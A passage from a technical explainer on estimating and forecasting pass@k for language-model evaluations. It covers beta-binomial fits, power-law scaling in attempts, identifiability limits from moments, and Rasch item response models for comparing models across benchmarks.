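pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b),

for any k, including k far above n. The ratio is easy to calculate as the product of k fractions: b/(a + b), then (b + 1)/(a + b + 1), and so on up to (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

| How p varies between items | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
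|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.25 on every item | 0.25 | 0.94 | almost 1 |
| a = 0.5, b = 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

All three models pass a quarter of their attempts. In the bottom row, most items have a pass rate near 0 or near 1, so extra attempts do little to raise the chance of solving them.

With two attempts per item, one can fit the model by hand. Let μ be the overall pass rate and q the share of items on which both attempts pass. Then

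ρ = (q − μ²)/(μ(1 − μ)), a + b = 1/ρ − 1, and a = μ(a + b).

If μ is 0.25 and q is 0.125, then ρ is 1/3, which gives a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. If every item had p = 0.25, q would be only 0.0625. With one attempt per item, q can't be estimated, so the data determine the ratio of a to b but not their sizes, and all three rows of the table fit equally well.

With few items, the forecast can be very sensitive to how the passes are spread across them. Suppose a model makes two attempts at each of 20 items and passes 10 of the 40 attempts. If both attempts pass on two of the items, the fit is a = 1 and b = 3, and the forecast of pass@100 is 0.97. If both pass on three items instead, the fit is a = 0.29 and b = 0.86, and the forecast falls by 20 percentage points to 0.77.

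The quantity ρ enters the variance of a pass count in the same way as a correlation between attempts. For a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the variance in ten attempts is four times the binomial value for p = 0.25. The forecast assumes that all the extra variation comes from differences in p between items. If the system repeats a cached answer, the fit will place the items' values of p near 0 or 1, even though fresh attempts might have solved many of those placed near 0.

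A fitted beta distribution can also be used as a prior for a single item. After c passes in n attempts, the distribution for that item's p is a beta distribution with parameters a + c and b + n − c. With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, an item with no passes in ten attempts has a 0.27 chance of at least one pass in the next ten and a 0.68 chance in the next hundred. Under the flat prior, these chances are 0.48 and 0.90. The fitted prior gives lower chances because it includes information from the other items about how common very hard items are.

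### Power laws in the number of attempts

Earlier researchers fitted a curve to pass@k itself. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had several families of open models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. A pass on MATH required only the right final answer, so some passes may have been lucky guesses.

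They found that the curves often followed

−log(pass@k) ≈ A · k^(−r),

with positive constants A and r for each model and dataset. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is roughly the share of items still unsolved, so the formula describes a failure rate that falls as a power of k. Brown and colleagues present the fit as early evidence and say that it is less exact than the laws relating a model's performance to its training. It was poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs, and for the Pythia models on CodeContests there was nothing to fit, because none of them solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

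A power law is surprising for independent attempts. The chance of failing all k attempts at any one item is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so eventually faster than any power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the Pythia results for 128 MATH problems and found that each problem's failure rate fell exponentially, while the average over problems followed a power law.

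Schaeffer and colleagues trace the difference to the hardest items. After k attempts, most of the unsolved items have p below about 1/k. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(r − 1), the share of items with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−r), which gives the power law. They prove that such a density produces a power law with exponent r for large k and that, under mild conditions, a power law requires such a density.

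For a beta distribution, the density near zero is proportional to p^(a − 1), so the exponent is a. With a = 0.5, the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/√k, and halving it takes four times as many attempts. With a = 0.25, halving it takes sixteen times as many. The parameter b affects the level of the curve, but neither b nor the number of easy items affects its final slope.

In the earlier data, Brown and colleagues noticed that models from the same family had pass@k curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways, when k was plotted on a logarithmic scale. This shift means the weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach the same pass@k. Two models with the same r but different values of A would behave this way, which may explain the pattern.

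The theorem applies to a continuous distribution of p, but a real benchmark has a finite number of items. If every item has p above zero, pass@k approaches 1 exponentially once k is well above 1/p for the hardest item. If some items have p = 0, pass@k levels off below 1. A power law can therefore fit well over the tested range of k and fail beyond it.

Schaeffer and colleagues used their result to estimate the exponent from the distribution of p instead of from the curve. Because n attempts are too few to distinguish between values of p below 1/n, they divided the range of p into bins, with one bin for everything below 1/n, and fitted a distribution to the number of items in each bin. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the curve.

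### Why Kazdan and colleagues fit the counts directly

Some of the same researchers later rejected both methods. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, wanted to predict pass@k at values of k well beyond the number of attempts they could afford per item. They have four objections to estimating pass@k at small k and extending a line fitted on logarithmic axes:

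1. The points on the line aren't independent, because the evaluator calculates all of them from the same pass counts.
2. They have unequal noise. For an item with p = 0.2 and ten attempts, the estimate of pass@1 has a standard deviation of 0.13 and the estimate of pass@10 has one of 0.31, but ordinary least squares gives them equal weight.
3. Some datasets may not follow a power law at all.
4. Where a power law does hold, it may appear only at large k, so the part of the curve that the evaluator can see has the wrong slope.

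An invented example shows how large an error the last problem can cause. Suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on 90% of items, and follows a beta distribution with a = 0.2 and b = 1 on the other 10%. Then pass@1 is 0.47, pass@10 is 0.86 and pass@1000 is 0.976. A power law of the kind that Brown and colleagues used, fitted to the first two values, predicts 0.994 for pass@1000, which would leave 0.6% of items unsolved instead of the true 2.4%. The prediction is too high because the easier 90% of items largely determine pass@1 and pass@10, while nearly all the items still unsolved after a thousand attempts are from the harder 10%.

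Kazdan and colleagues tested a different, weaker regression. They model log(pass@k) as a straight line in log k, and since pass@k rises with k, the line eventually exceeds 1. In the invented case, it would predict a pass@1000 of 2.9. They report that this regression often gave impossible values, which they cut off at 1. The formula of Brown and colleagues cannot exceed 1 when A is positive, so it avoids this failure, but the four objections still apply to it.

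Kazdan and colleagues argue that the binned fit is biased. They simulated 10,000 items with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100 attempts at each. The binned method put far too many items near zero, which they attribute to the unequal widths of the bins, so its forecasts of pass@k were too low. The method also included a third parameter for the largest possible p, with an estimator borrowed from a different distribution. In their tests, a third parameter did not improve predictions even when they estimated it properly. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the binned method only to estimate the exponent, and Kazdan and colleagues extended it to pass@k.

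They instead fit a beta-binomial model directly to the pairs of c and n. They tested it on the results Brown and colleagues recorded for 128 problems each from MATH and CodeContests, with 10,000 attempts per problem. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, or about 78 per problem, to forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000. They computed the true values from the full set of attempts.

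The beta-binomial forecasts were closest to the true values across models on both datasets. On MATH, they had the lowest mean squared error for nearly every combination of k and budget. The binned method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, and the regression did worst.

The comparison changed both the fitting method and the allocation of attempts, since only the beta-binomial method could concentrate its attempts on the hardest items. Kazdan and colleagues say they couldn't easily isolate the benefit of this allocation on the real data. A simulation comes closer to isolating the effect of the fit. With 64 items, four attempts at each and p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical error in pass@1000 was about 0.4 percentage points for the beta-binomial model and 17 for the binned method. This is the best possible case for the beta-binomial model, because an even spread is a beta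 distribution with a = b = 1.

With 10,000 attempts per problem, Kazdan and colleagues cannot measure a success probability p below about 1 in 10,000, and they acknowledge that developers of frontier models may need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude higher. The beta distribution also has no separate group of items with p = 0, so its forecast of pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, even if the model cannot solve some items.

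### Forecasts from five attempts

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested the approach with much less data per item. Their data covered 104 pairs of one model and one benchmark, with 80 attempts at every item. They used each method to estimate pass@60 from five of these attempts per item, then compared the results with the unbiased estimate from all 80.

Their method uses a mixture of up to four beta distributions, so it can represent a benchmark with, for example, a cluster of easy items and a cluster of hard ones. The forecast is the weighted average of the components' forecasts. They chose the number of components using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The table gives the average absolute error in pass@60, in percentage points.

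| Benchmarks | Groups | Items per group | Plug-in estimate | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 20 models | 80 | 30 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| Competition mathematics, 4 model settings | 20 | 30 to 53 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| SuperGPQA, 4 model settings | 4 | 3,600 | 17.9 | 1.6 |

The plug-in estimate is a weak baseline because it is known to be biased, but it is what an evaluator would get by treating each item separately. The mixture's advantage was largest on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where thousands of items help estimate the distribution of p. The SuperGPQA groups also differ from the others in their models and questions, so the number of items may not be the only reason.

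The criterion chose a single beta distribution rather than a mixture in 95% of all fits, and in every SuperGPQA fit with five attempts, so the results are mostly further evidence for the ordinary beta-binomial model. With 35 or more attempts per item, however, three quarters of the SuperGPQA fits used at least two components. This suggests that a single beta distribution is an approximation, and that small samples contain too little data to improve on it.

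The same fit gives the chance that all k attempts pass, which matters for systems that must be reliable. This chance is B(a + k, b)/B(a, b), which depends on the high end of the distribution of p instead of the low end. Forecasts of it at k = 60 were somewhat worse, with an average error of 9.9 points on the second set of mathematics benchmarks.

Once n reaches k, the unbiased estimator is better than the mixture. With 60 attempts per item and k = 60, its errors on the three collections were 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 points, compared with 1.7, 1.8 and 0.2 for the mixture. The test favours the unbiased estimator, because the reference values come from the same formula and include the same 60 attempts. But the mixture has little advantage in this range anyway, since it relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution that the evaluator no longer needs. Tironi and colleagues recommend the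 unbiased estimator whenever every item has at least k attempts, and the mixture for larger k.

They also cite work by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2026) that uses the beta-binomial model with Bayesian priors to estimate pass@k from fewer samples. Their own method has no prior on a and b, and derives confidence intervals from how sharply the likelihood falls around the best fit. With five attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the 95% intervals for pass@60 contained the reference value for all 20 models.

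That is a modest result, because the intervals were 25 points wide on average. They account for the possibility that another 30 problems would be easier or harder, but the reference value comes from the same 30 problems, so they should contain it more than 95% of the time. For one model on the 3,600 SuperGPQA questions, the average width was under 3 points. An evaluator with 30 items and five attempts at each can make a reasonable forecast of pass@60, but usually can't use it to tell which of two similar models would solve more.

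## What a fixed number of attempts cannot reveal

When k is larger than n, a beta-binomial forecast of pass@k depends partly on the pass counts and partly on the assumed shape of the distribution of success probabilities. Singh and Singh prove that if every item gets n attempts, the distribution of pass counts determines pass@k for every k up to n. For larger k, the distribution usually leaves a range of possible values, even with an unlimited number of items.

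Singh and Singh's paper is a preprint from September 2026, and nobody seems to have published a response yet. The mathematics behind it is much older. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that statisticians have often regarded this kind of model as unidentifiable for the same reason. Singh and Singh add the application to pass@k, with calculations on real evaluation data.

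### From pass counts to moments

The j-th moment of the distribution of p, written m_j, is the average of p^j over items. It is also the chance that j attempts at a randomly chosen item all pass, so m₁ is pass@1.

With two attempts per item, the chances of the three possible counts are

P(2 passes) = m₂, P(1 pass) = 2(m₁ − m₂), P(0 passes) = 1 − 2m₁ + m₂.

We can calculate these chances from m₁ and m₂, and work back from the chances to m₁ and m₂. More generally, for any n, the chances of the n + 1 possible pass counts carry exactly the same information as the first n moments. The binomial formula for c passes in n attempts contains no power of p above n when multiplied out, and only n of the chances are free because all n + 1 must add up to 1.

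The share of items that a model fails to solve in k attempts also depends on moments:

1 − pass@k = average of (1 − p)^k = 1 − k·m₁ + C(k, 2)·m₂ − … ± m_k.

The counts supply every term in the formula if k is at most n. If k is n + 1, the formula also includes a moment that the counts don't supply. Because p lies between 0 and 1, the known moments limit the value of this moment, but they usually don't determine it.

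To prove that the gap exists for every k above n, Singh and Singh start with p spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add a small multiple of the Legendre polynomial of degree n + 1 to the density. This polynomial averages to zero when multiplied by any power of p below n + 1, so adding it leaves the first n moments and all the pass counts unchanged but changes pass@k for every k above n.

Testing more items gives a more precise estimate of how often each pass count occurs, but it cannot distinguish two distributions of pass probability that produce the same frequencies of pass counts. More attempts per item can distinguish them, because each extra attempt lets us estimate one more moment of the distribution.

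### Three distributions with the same counts

Suppose that a model makes three attempts at each of a very large number of items, and a quarter of the items end up at each count from 0 to 3. Each of these distributions of p would produce exactly that result:

- **Even spread:** p is uniform between 0 and 1.
- **Two values:** p is 0.211 on half the items and 0.789 on the other half.
- **Three values:** p is 0 on a sixth of the items, 0.5 on two thirds and 1 on a sixth.

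The share of items with no passes in three attempts, for example, is (0.789³ + 0.211³)/2 = 0.25 when the pass probability takes two values and 1/6 + (2/3)(1/8) = 0.25 when it takes three. All three distributions have the same first three moments (1/2, 1/3 and 1/4) and first differ at the fourth.

| Attempts per item | Unsolved, even spread | Unsolved, two values | Unsolved, three values |
|---|---|---|---|
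| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | about 2.5 in 100 billion | 16.7% |

After 100 attempts, the model either has solved almost every item or has a sixth of them left that it will never solve. At every k above 3, any distribution with these counts gives a pass@k between those of the two-value and three-value distributions, so pass@100 is between 0.833 and almost 1. This range, called the identified interval, does not include sampling error, because it is calculated as if the evaluator knew the count distribution exactly.

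A beta-binomial model fitted to these counts gives a = b = 1, the even spread, and forecasts a pass@100 of 0.990. Because the other two distributions also fit the data perfectly, no test of fit could show that the forecast was wrong.

Given enough items, a fourth attempt at each would distinguish the three distributions. The differences are small, so telling the even spread from the two-value distribution would take several hundred items. Even with four attempts, other distributions would produce the same expected pass counts as the even spread.

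A fixed number of attempts also cannot reveal the exponent of a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the exponent to the density of p near zero, and Singh and Singh constructed two smooth densities that give identical counts but different exponents. The share of unsolved items eventually falls in proportion to 1/k² under one density and 1/k under the other. With 64 attempts per item, the two densities are so similar that the difference in exponent would matter only after about ten thousand attempts.

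### When the counts give a unique answer

Some count distributions are compatible with only one distribution of p. If a model makes at least two attempts at every item and always passes either all of them or none, then p must be 0 or 1 on every item, and pass@k equals pass@1 for every k. If m₂ equals m₁², the variance of p is zero, so every item has the same p and pass@k is known for every k.

More generally, if p takes K different values, all strictly between 0 and 1, and each item gets at least 2K attempts, no other distribution of p produces the same distribution of pass counts. If the two-value distribution above were the true one, four attempts per item would be enough to identify it, given an unlimited number of items.

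An evaluator who assumes in advance that there are only K values needs one fewer attempt. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives this condition as n ≥ 2K − 1, which Henry Teicher proved in 1961. With three attempts and two assumed values, only 0.211 and 0.789 fit the counts above, but only because the assumption excludes the other two distributions.

Real data can't confirm that an evaluation is one of these special cases. A finite sample only approximates the true count distribution, and a small change in that distribution is enough to make other underlying distributions possible again.

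### How wide the intervals are on real data

Singh and Singh calculated identified intervals from data released by Brown and colleagues, using four combinations of a Llama-3 model and a benchmark, each with 127 to 140 problems. They treated each problem's pass rate over 10,000 attempts as its true p. They then worked out the distribution of counts an evaluator would get from only 16 or 64 attempts at each of an unlimited number of such problems, and which values of pass@1000 would be compatible with that distribution.

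| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Interval from n = 16 | Interval from n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 0.214% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, we can estimate an interval for the share of problems that would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Its upper end is about 1.5 times its lower end on CodeContests and over 2,600 times its lower end for the 70B model on MATH. The CodeContests interval is still the wider one in percentage points, with pass@1000 between 22% and 50%, compared with 92% to almost 100% for the 70B model on MATH. The ratio matters for estimating how many problems will remain unsolved, and the difference in percentage points matters more for comparing scores.

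With 64 attempts, the intervals become very narrow. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ends of the interval differ by less than one part in 10^46. The 70B model has a pass rate above 0.2 on 126 of the 127 problems and passes the remaining one 13 times in 10,000. That problem accounts for nearly all the failures at k = 1000, and the 64 moments are enough to distinguish it from the rest.

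Singh and Singh used 120-digit arithmetic because ordinary 16-digit arithmetic could not resolve any of the four cases at n = 64. No real evaluation could achieve that precision. An evaluator with 127 items knows the count distribution to two or three digits at best. The narrow intervals therefore show that 64 attempts contain nearly all the necessary information in principle, not that an evaluator could extract it from a benchmark of this size.

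No simple rule predicts the width of the interval. On GSM8K, the interval is the narrowest of the four even though all the remaining failure comes from items with p between 1/k and 1/n, which n attempts will often miss and k attempts will usually solve. In a synthetic test with 128 items, Singh and Singh kept the nine hardest items the same and changed only the pass rates of the easy ones. At n = 16, the relative width varied by a factor of 28. Easy items affect the width because the same 16 moments have to describe them too.

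### The beta-binomial forecast on GSM8K

On CodeContests, the 70B model never solved 87 of the 140 problems in 10,000 attempts. The table above uses the raw pass rates, so it treats these problems as impossible. A different convention, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half a pass and half a failure to each problem's record:

p = (c + 1/2)/(10,000 + 1).

A problem with no passes then has p = 0.00005 instead of 0, and about a 5% chance of at least one pass in 1,000 attempts. On CodeContests, this change alone lowers the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts from 71.3% to 67.8%. Even 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to show which figure is more accurate.

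Singh and Singh used the Jeffreys convention to test beta-binomial forecasts. They fitted the model to the counts that 64 attempts would produce. The reference column gives the median and 95% interval for the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Reference | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
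| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |

The GSM8K forecast is too low by a factor of more than 85, even compared with the bottom of the reference interval. A beta distribution that fits 126 fairly easy problems gives almost no probability to a very hard one. But this error depends on one problem and amounts to only about 0.2 percentage points of pass@1000. In percentage points, the CodeContests forecast is the worst of the four, about 4 points too pessimistic.

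### A bound from unsolved items alone

An evaluator can also calculate a range for pass@k using only the share of items with no passes. This range accounts for sampling error and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

Let X = (1 − p)^n be the chance that an item remains unsolved after n attempts. The chance that it remains unsolved after k attempts is then X^(k/n). Since X is at most 1 and k/n is at least 1, X^(k/n) is no larger than X. By Jensen's inequality, the average of X^(k/n) is also at least as large as the average of X, raised to the power k/n. If u is the average of X, then

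u^(k/n) ≤ 1 − pass@k ≤ u.

The lower limit is exact when every item has the same p, and the upper limit is exact when p is always 0 or 1. The evaluator can only estimate u, so Singh and Singh replace u with an exact binomial confidence interval from a to b. The share unsolved after k attempts then lies between a^(k/n) and b with at least the same confidence.

Model B left 8 of 20 items unsolved after ten attempts each. If the items are a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval for u, the share of that population left unsolved after ten attempts, is 0.19 to 0.64. After 20 attempts, the share unsolved is therefore between 0.19² ≈ 0.04 and 0.64, so pass@20 is between 0.36 and 0.96. After 100 attempts, the lower limit on the share unsolved is below one in ten million, so pass@100 could be almost 1.

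The bound is usually too wide to be much use at large k. When Singh and Singh simulated evaluations based on the 8B model's MATH results, with n = 16 and k = 1000, the typical interval for the unsolved share ran from 10^−38 to 0.42. They describe how to construct a narrower interval, which would use all the counts and allow for the sampling error in each, but they have not implemented it.

### How well forecasts do anyway

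Singh and Singh want evaluators to report direct estimates, identified intervals and model-based forecasts as separate kinds of result. For the example with three attempts per item, these would be:

| Kind of result | Quantity | Value | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | pass@3 | 0.75 | Independent attempts with one p per item |
| Identified interval | pass@100 | 0.833 to almost 1 | The same, with the count distribution known exactly |
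| Beta-binomial forecast | pass@100 | 0.990 | Independent attempts, and p follows a beta distribution |

A forecast can be accurate even when the data don't identify the quantity it predicts. Kazdan and colleagues predicted pass@1000 well from about 78 attempts per problem. Tironi and colleagues used ten attempts per item to estimate the chance that 60 attempts would all pass, which is the 60th moment of the distribution. Their mixture of beta distributions had an average error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the plug-in estimate. Singh and Singh accept this kind of evidence for parametric forecasts. They argue that success on held-out data supports the assumed distribution for benchmarks like those tested, but a new benchmark may have a different distribution.

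Kazdan and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They show that their fitted model converges to a single beta distribution as the number of attempts grows, and they note that its prediction need not equal the true pass@k. By contrast, *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) shows that, for a broader class of models, population averages can be estimated accurately even when the full distribution is not identified. In its numerical examples, the ambiguity shrinks quickly as the number of responses per unit grows. The narrow intervals at n = 64 fit that pattern.

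*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) provides the most demanding test of forecasts at large k. It also states the same limit of n moments as Singh and Singh, without citing them. Yang trained five versions of a small mathematics model, four by reinforcement learning and one on worked solutions, and asked whether each would solve more problems than the original at large k. Each model made 256 attempts at each of 3,000 problems. Yang fitted a flexible distribution to the counts and recorded its forecasts before drawing 4,096 new attempts from each model on the 700 hardest problems.

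All 45 measured differences fell inside the forecasts' 90% intervals, but at k = 4,096 those intervals were about 6 percentage points wide, while the differences were below 1 point. The central forecast for the model trained on worked solutions was 0.3 points behind the original, but the measured result was 0.8 points ahead (95% band: 0.2 to 1.4). The forecasts were better close to n. The other four models were forecast to fall behind at between 196 and 321 attempts, and the measured range was 178 to 234.

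Yang gives the example of two problems that a model has a 0.001 and a 0.00001 probability of solving on each attempt. For either problem, the model has at least a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, it has a 98% chance of solving the first problem at least once, but only a 4% chance of solving the second. Yang therefore advises evaluators to run the number of attempts, k, that they want to make claims about.

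### Fixed benchmarks

The theorem applies when items are random draws from a population and the evaluator uses only how often each pass count occurs. Many evaluators care about one fixed list of items and know which count belongs to which item. Singh and Singh point out that in this case every p is formally identified. Each value of p gives a different chance of no passes on an item, (1 − p)^n, so that chance determines p. Once every p is known, pass@k can be calculated for every k.

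This is less helpful than it sounds. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. For a population, unlimited data means ever more items with n attempts each, but for a fixed list it means repeating the n attempts on the same items, which is the same as making more attempts. An evaluator who runs the benchmark once has only n attempts per item, and ten failures on an item are compatible with any p from 0 to about 0.26.

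With a fixed list, the evaluator can go back to particular items. To measure pass@100 directly after ten attempts at each item, the evaluator needs to retry only the unsolved ones, until each has a pass or has had 100 attempts in total. The share of all items that still have no passes is an unbiased estimate of 1 − pass@100. For model B, this would take at most 720 more attempts on its 8 unsolved items, instead of 1,800 on all 20. A claim about pass@1000 would still depend on an assumed distribution.

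## Estimating ability and difficulty together

Two models often have results on different items, because evaluators run new models on new, harder benchmarks and rarely rerun the old ones. Comparing average pass rates then favours whichever model got the easier items. Kang (2026) argues in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* that simple averages produce substantially misleading rankings when models have attempted different items that vary widely in difficulty. Item response models address this problem by estimating every model's ability and every item's difficulty together, from the whole table of pass counts.

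### The Rasch model for pass counts

The simplest item response model is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who described it in 1960 in a book on intelligence and attainment tests. For a model with ability θ that makes n attempts at an item of difficulty b and passes c of them,

c ~ Binomial(n, p), where log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b.

If a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its probability of passing, p, is 0.5. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing, p/(1 − p), by about 2.7 on every item. The number of attempts can differ between pairs of model and item.

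Suppose model C passes 7 of 10 attempts at items of difficulty −1, and model D passes 3 of 10 at items of difficulty 2. The log-odds of 0.7 is 0.85 and the log-odds of 0.3 is −0.85, so the estimated abilities are

C: −1 + 0.85 = −0.15, and D: 2 − 0.85 = 1.15.

On an item of difficulty 0, C would pass about 46% of attempts and D about 76%, so D looks better despite its lower pass rate. However, ten attempts each are weak evidence. The standard error of each ability is 1/√(np(1 − p)), or 0.69, so the gap of 1.31 has a standard error of 0.98. With 100 attempts each and the same pass rates, the standard error of the gap would fall to 0.31.

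The ranking also depends on D's items being 3 units harder. If they were less than 1.69 units harder, C would rank higher. We cannot estimate this difference from C's and D's results alone, because the two models have no items in common. We can estimate it from a third model that attempted both sets. If that model passes 82% of attempts at C's items and 18% at D's, its log-odds are about 1.5 and −1.5, which gives the difference of 3. A longer chain of shared models and items would also work, but without any chain we cannot use the data to put C and D on one scale.

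The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each θ − b unchanged, so evaluators fix the zero by convention, often by setting the average ability to zero. An ability of 1.15 in one analysis can be compared with 1.15 in another only if the two analyses share a convention and some items or models.

### Equal attempts and the pass@1 order

To fit the model by maximum likelihood, the evaluator looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed counts most probable. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is the sum of

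c(θ − b) − n·log(1 + e^(θ − b))

over all pairs of model and item. Setting its derivative with respect to one model's ability to zero gives

sum of c = sum of np,

where both sums run over the items that the model attempted. The estimated ability is the value at which the expected number of passes equals the observed number. It follows that if all models make the same number of attempts at the same items, ability rises with total passes and the models have the same order as on pass@1.

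Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) estimated ability and difficulty together in *CWE-bench*. They gave eleven AI agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks, which involve finding and repairing security flaws planted in real open-source software. They point out that the fitted abilities rank the agents in the same order as pass@1, and that the model's benefit is putting tasks and agents on one scale. On a task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77% for the four leading agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five.

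Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass@1, at 67.1%. An estimated 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) have difficulties above its ability, so it would fail most attempts at each of them. Each ability estimate describes a model together with its software harness, since different agents used different harnesses. Statisticians can add separate terms for prompts and scaffolds to θ − b.

### Discrimination and guessing

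The Rasch model assumes that a unit of ability has the same effect on the odds for every item. The two-parameter logistic model drops this assumption by giving each item a discrimination a:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b).

An item with a high a sharply separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. If a is 0, ability doesn't affect the result. The unit of the scale is now arbitrary too, because halving all abilities and difficulties while doubling every a leaves each p the same. Evaluators can fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of the abilities to 1.

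When the fit includes discrimination, a, passes on different items have different weights. Suppose two items both have difficulty 0, but a is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Model E passes 8 of 10 attempts at the first and 4 of 10 at the second, and model F does the reverse. Both have 12 passes in 20, but E's estimated ability is 0.57 and F's is −0.05. The fit gives the first item more weight as the better test of ability, which is reasonable only if a is well estimated.

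Multiple-choice items may also need a guessing parameter g, the success probability of a model with very low ability:

p = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

With four options and g = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes 62.5% of attempts instead of 50%. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives the slope of the curve at that point as a(1 − g)/4, so guessing makes the curve a quarter less steep there. A model that passes about 25% of attempts could have almost any low ability, and more attempts at the same item would do little to narrow it down.

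### Items that no model passes

When no model passes an item, maximum likelihood gives it infinite difficulty, because a count of zero is most likely when p = 0. An item that every model always passes gets a difficulty of minus infinity. Neither kind of item helps rank the models. CWE-bench has 250 tasks, 20 of which no agent solved.

A Bayesian fit avoids infinite estimates by giving the difficulties a prior distribution, usually a normal one. But the estimate for an item with no passes depends heavily on the prior. Suppose ten models with an ability of 0 each make four attempts at such an item. The table shows the most probable difficulty under three normal priors centred on 0.

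| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated difficulty | Predicted p for these models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 7% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2% |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.5% |

Each row has the same data, 40 failures, but the predictions differ by a factor of more than ten. A hierarchical model makes the choice of the prior's width less arbitrary by estimating it from all the items, but it still assumes that unsolved items come from the same distribution as the rest, which is false for an item with a broken test. A similar problem arises for a model that passes everything, since its estimated ability is finite only because of the prior on ability.

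### The number of attempts as an offset

When the evaluator has full counts, the binomial formula already includes n, and a model with one attempt per item simply gets a less precise estimate than a model with ten. More care is needed if the records show only whether each item was passed at least once. Let q be the chance of at least one pass in n independent attempts. All n attempts fail with probability

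1 − q = (1 − p)^n.

Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

−log(1 − q) = n × (−log(1 − p)),

and taking logarithms again gives

log(−log(1 − q)) = log n + log(−log(1 − p)).

The function log(−log(1 − x)) is called the complementary log-log link. If the evaluator sets it to θ − b for a single attempt, it equals log n + θ − b for the "passed at least once" label. The term log n is an offset, meaning that the fit keeps its coefficient at 1 instead of estimating it. The abilities and difficulties then describe single attempts, whatever n was for each model.

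Model A solved 8 of 20 items with one attempt per item, and model B solved 12 of 20 with ten attempts per item. For simplicity, we assume every item has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Share solved, q | log(−log(1 − q)) | Offset, log n | Ability | p per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | −0.09 | 2.30 | −2.39 | 0.088 |

A leads B by 1.72 units with the offset, but B would appear more able without it. Doubling the number of attempts has the same effect on q as raising ability by log 2, or 0.69.

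The estimate of 0.088 for B is correct only if the items are equally hard for it. Otherwise, B's average p could be as high as 0.60. A joint fit can use other models' results to estimate the difficulties, but this assumes that the same items are hard for B as for those models.

Adding log n to the ordinary log-odds is an approximation that is good when np is well below 1. With n = 10, it gives q = 0.91 instead of 0.999 when p is 0.5, and 0.50 instead of 0.61 when p is 0.09. An evaluator who wants to keep the Rasch model can calculate p from θ − b as usual and put 1 − (1 − p)^n directly into the likelihood for each label. The same fit can then combine labels from some models with full counts from others.

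The labels contain less information than the counts. For one item, the fraction of the count's information about p that the label retains equals the probability that an item with at least one pass has exactly one. With ten attempts, this is 63% at p = 0.09 but only 1% at p = 0.5, because models with p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 would both almost always solve the item.

The offset also assumes that attempts are independent. If a system always repeats its first answer, the coefficient of log n should be 0 rather than 1. With enough variation in n, an evaluator can check this assumption by estimating the coefficient, although a value below 1 could also mean that the difficulties fail to capture how p varies. The formula accounts only for the number of attempts. A longer token limit changes p itself, so the evaluator has to estimate its effect.

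### Overdispersion across models

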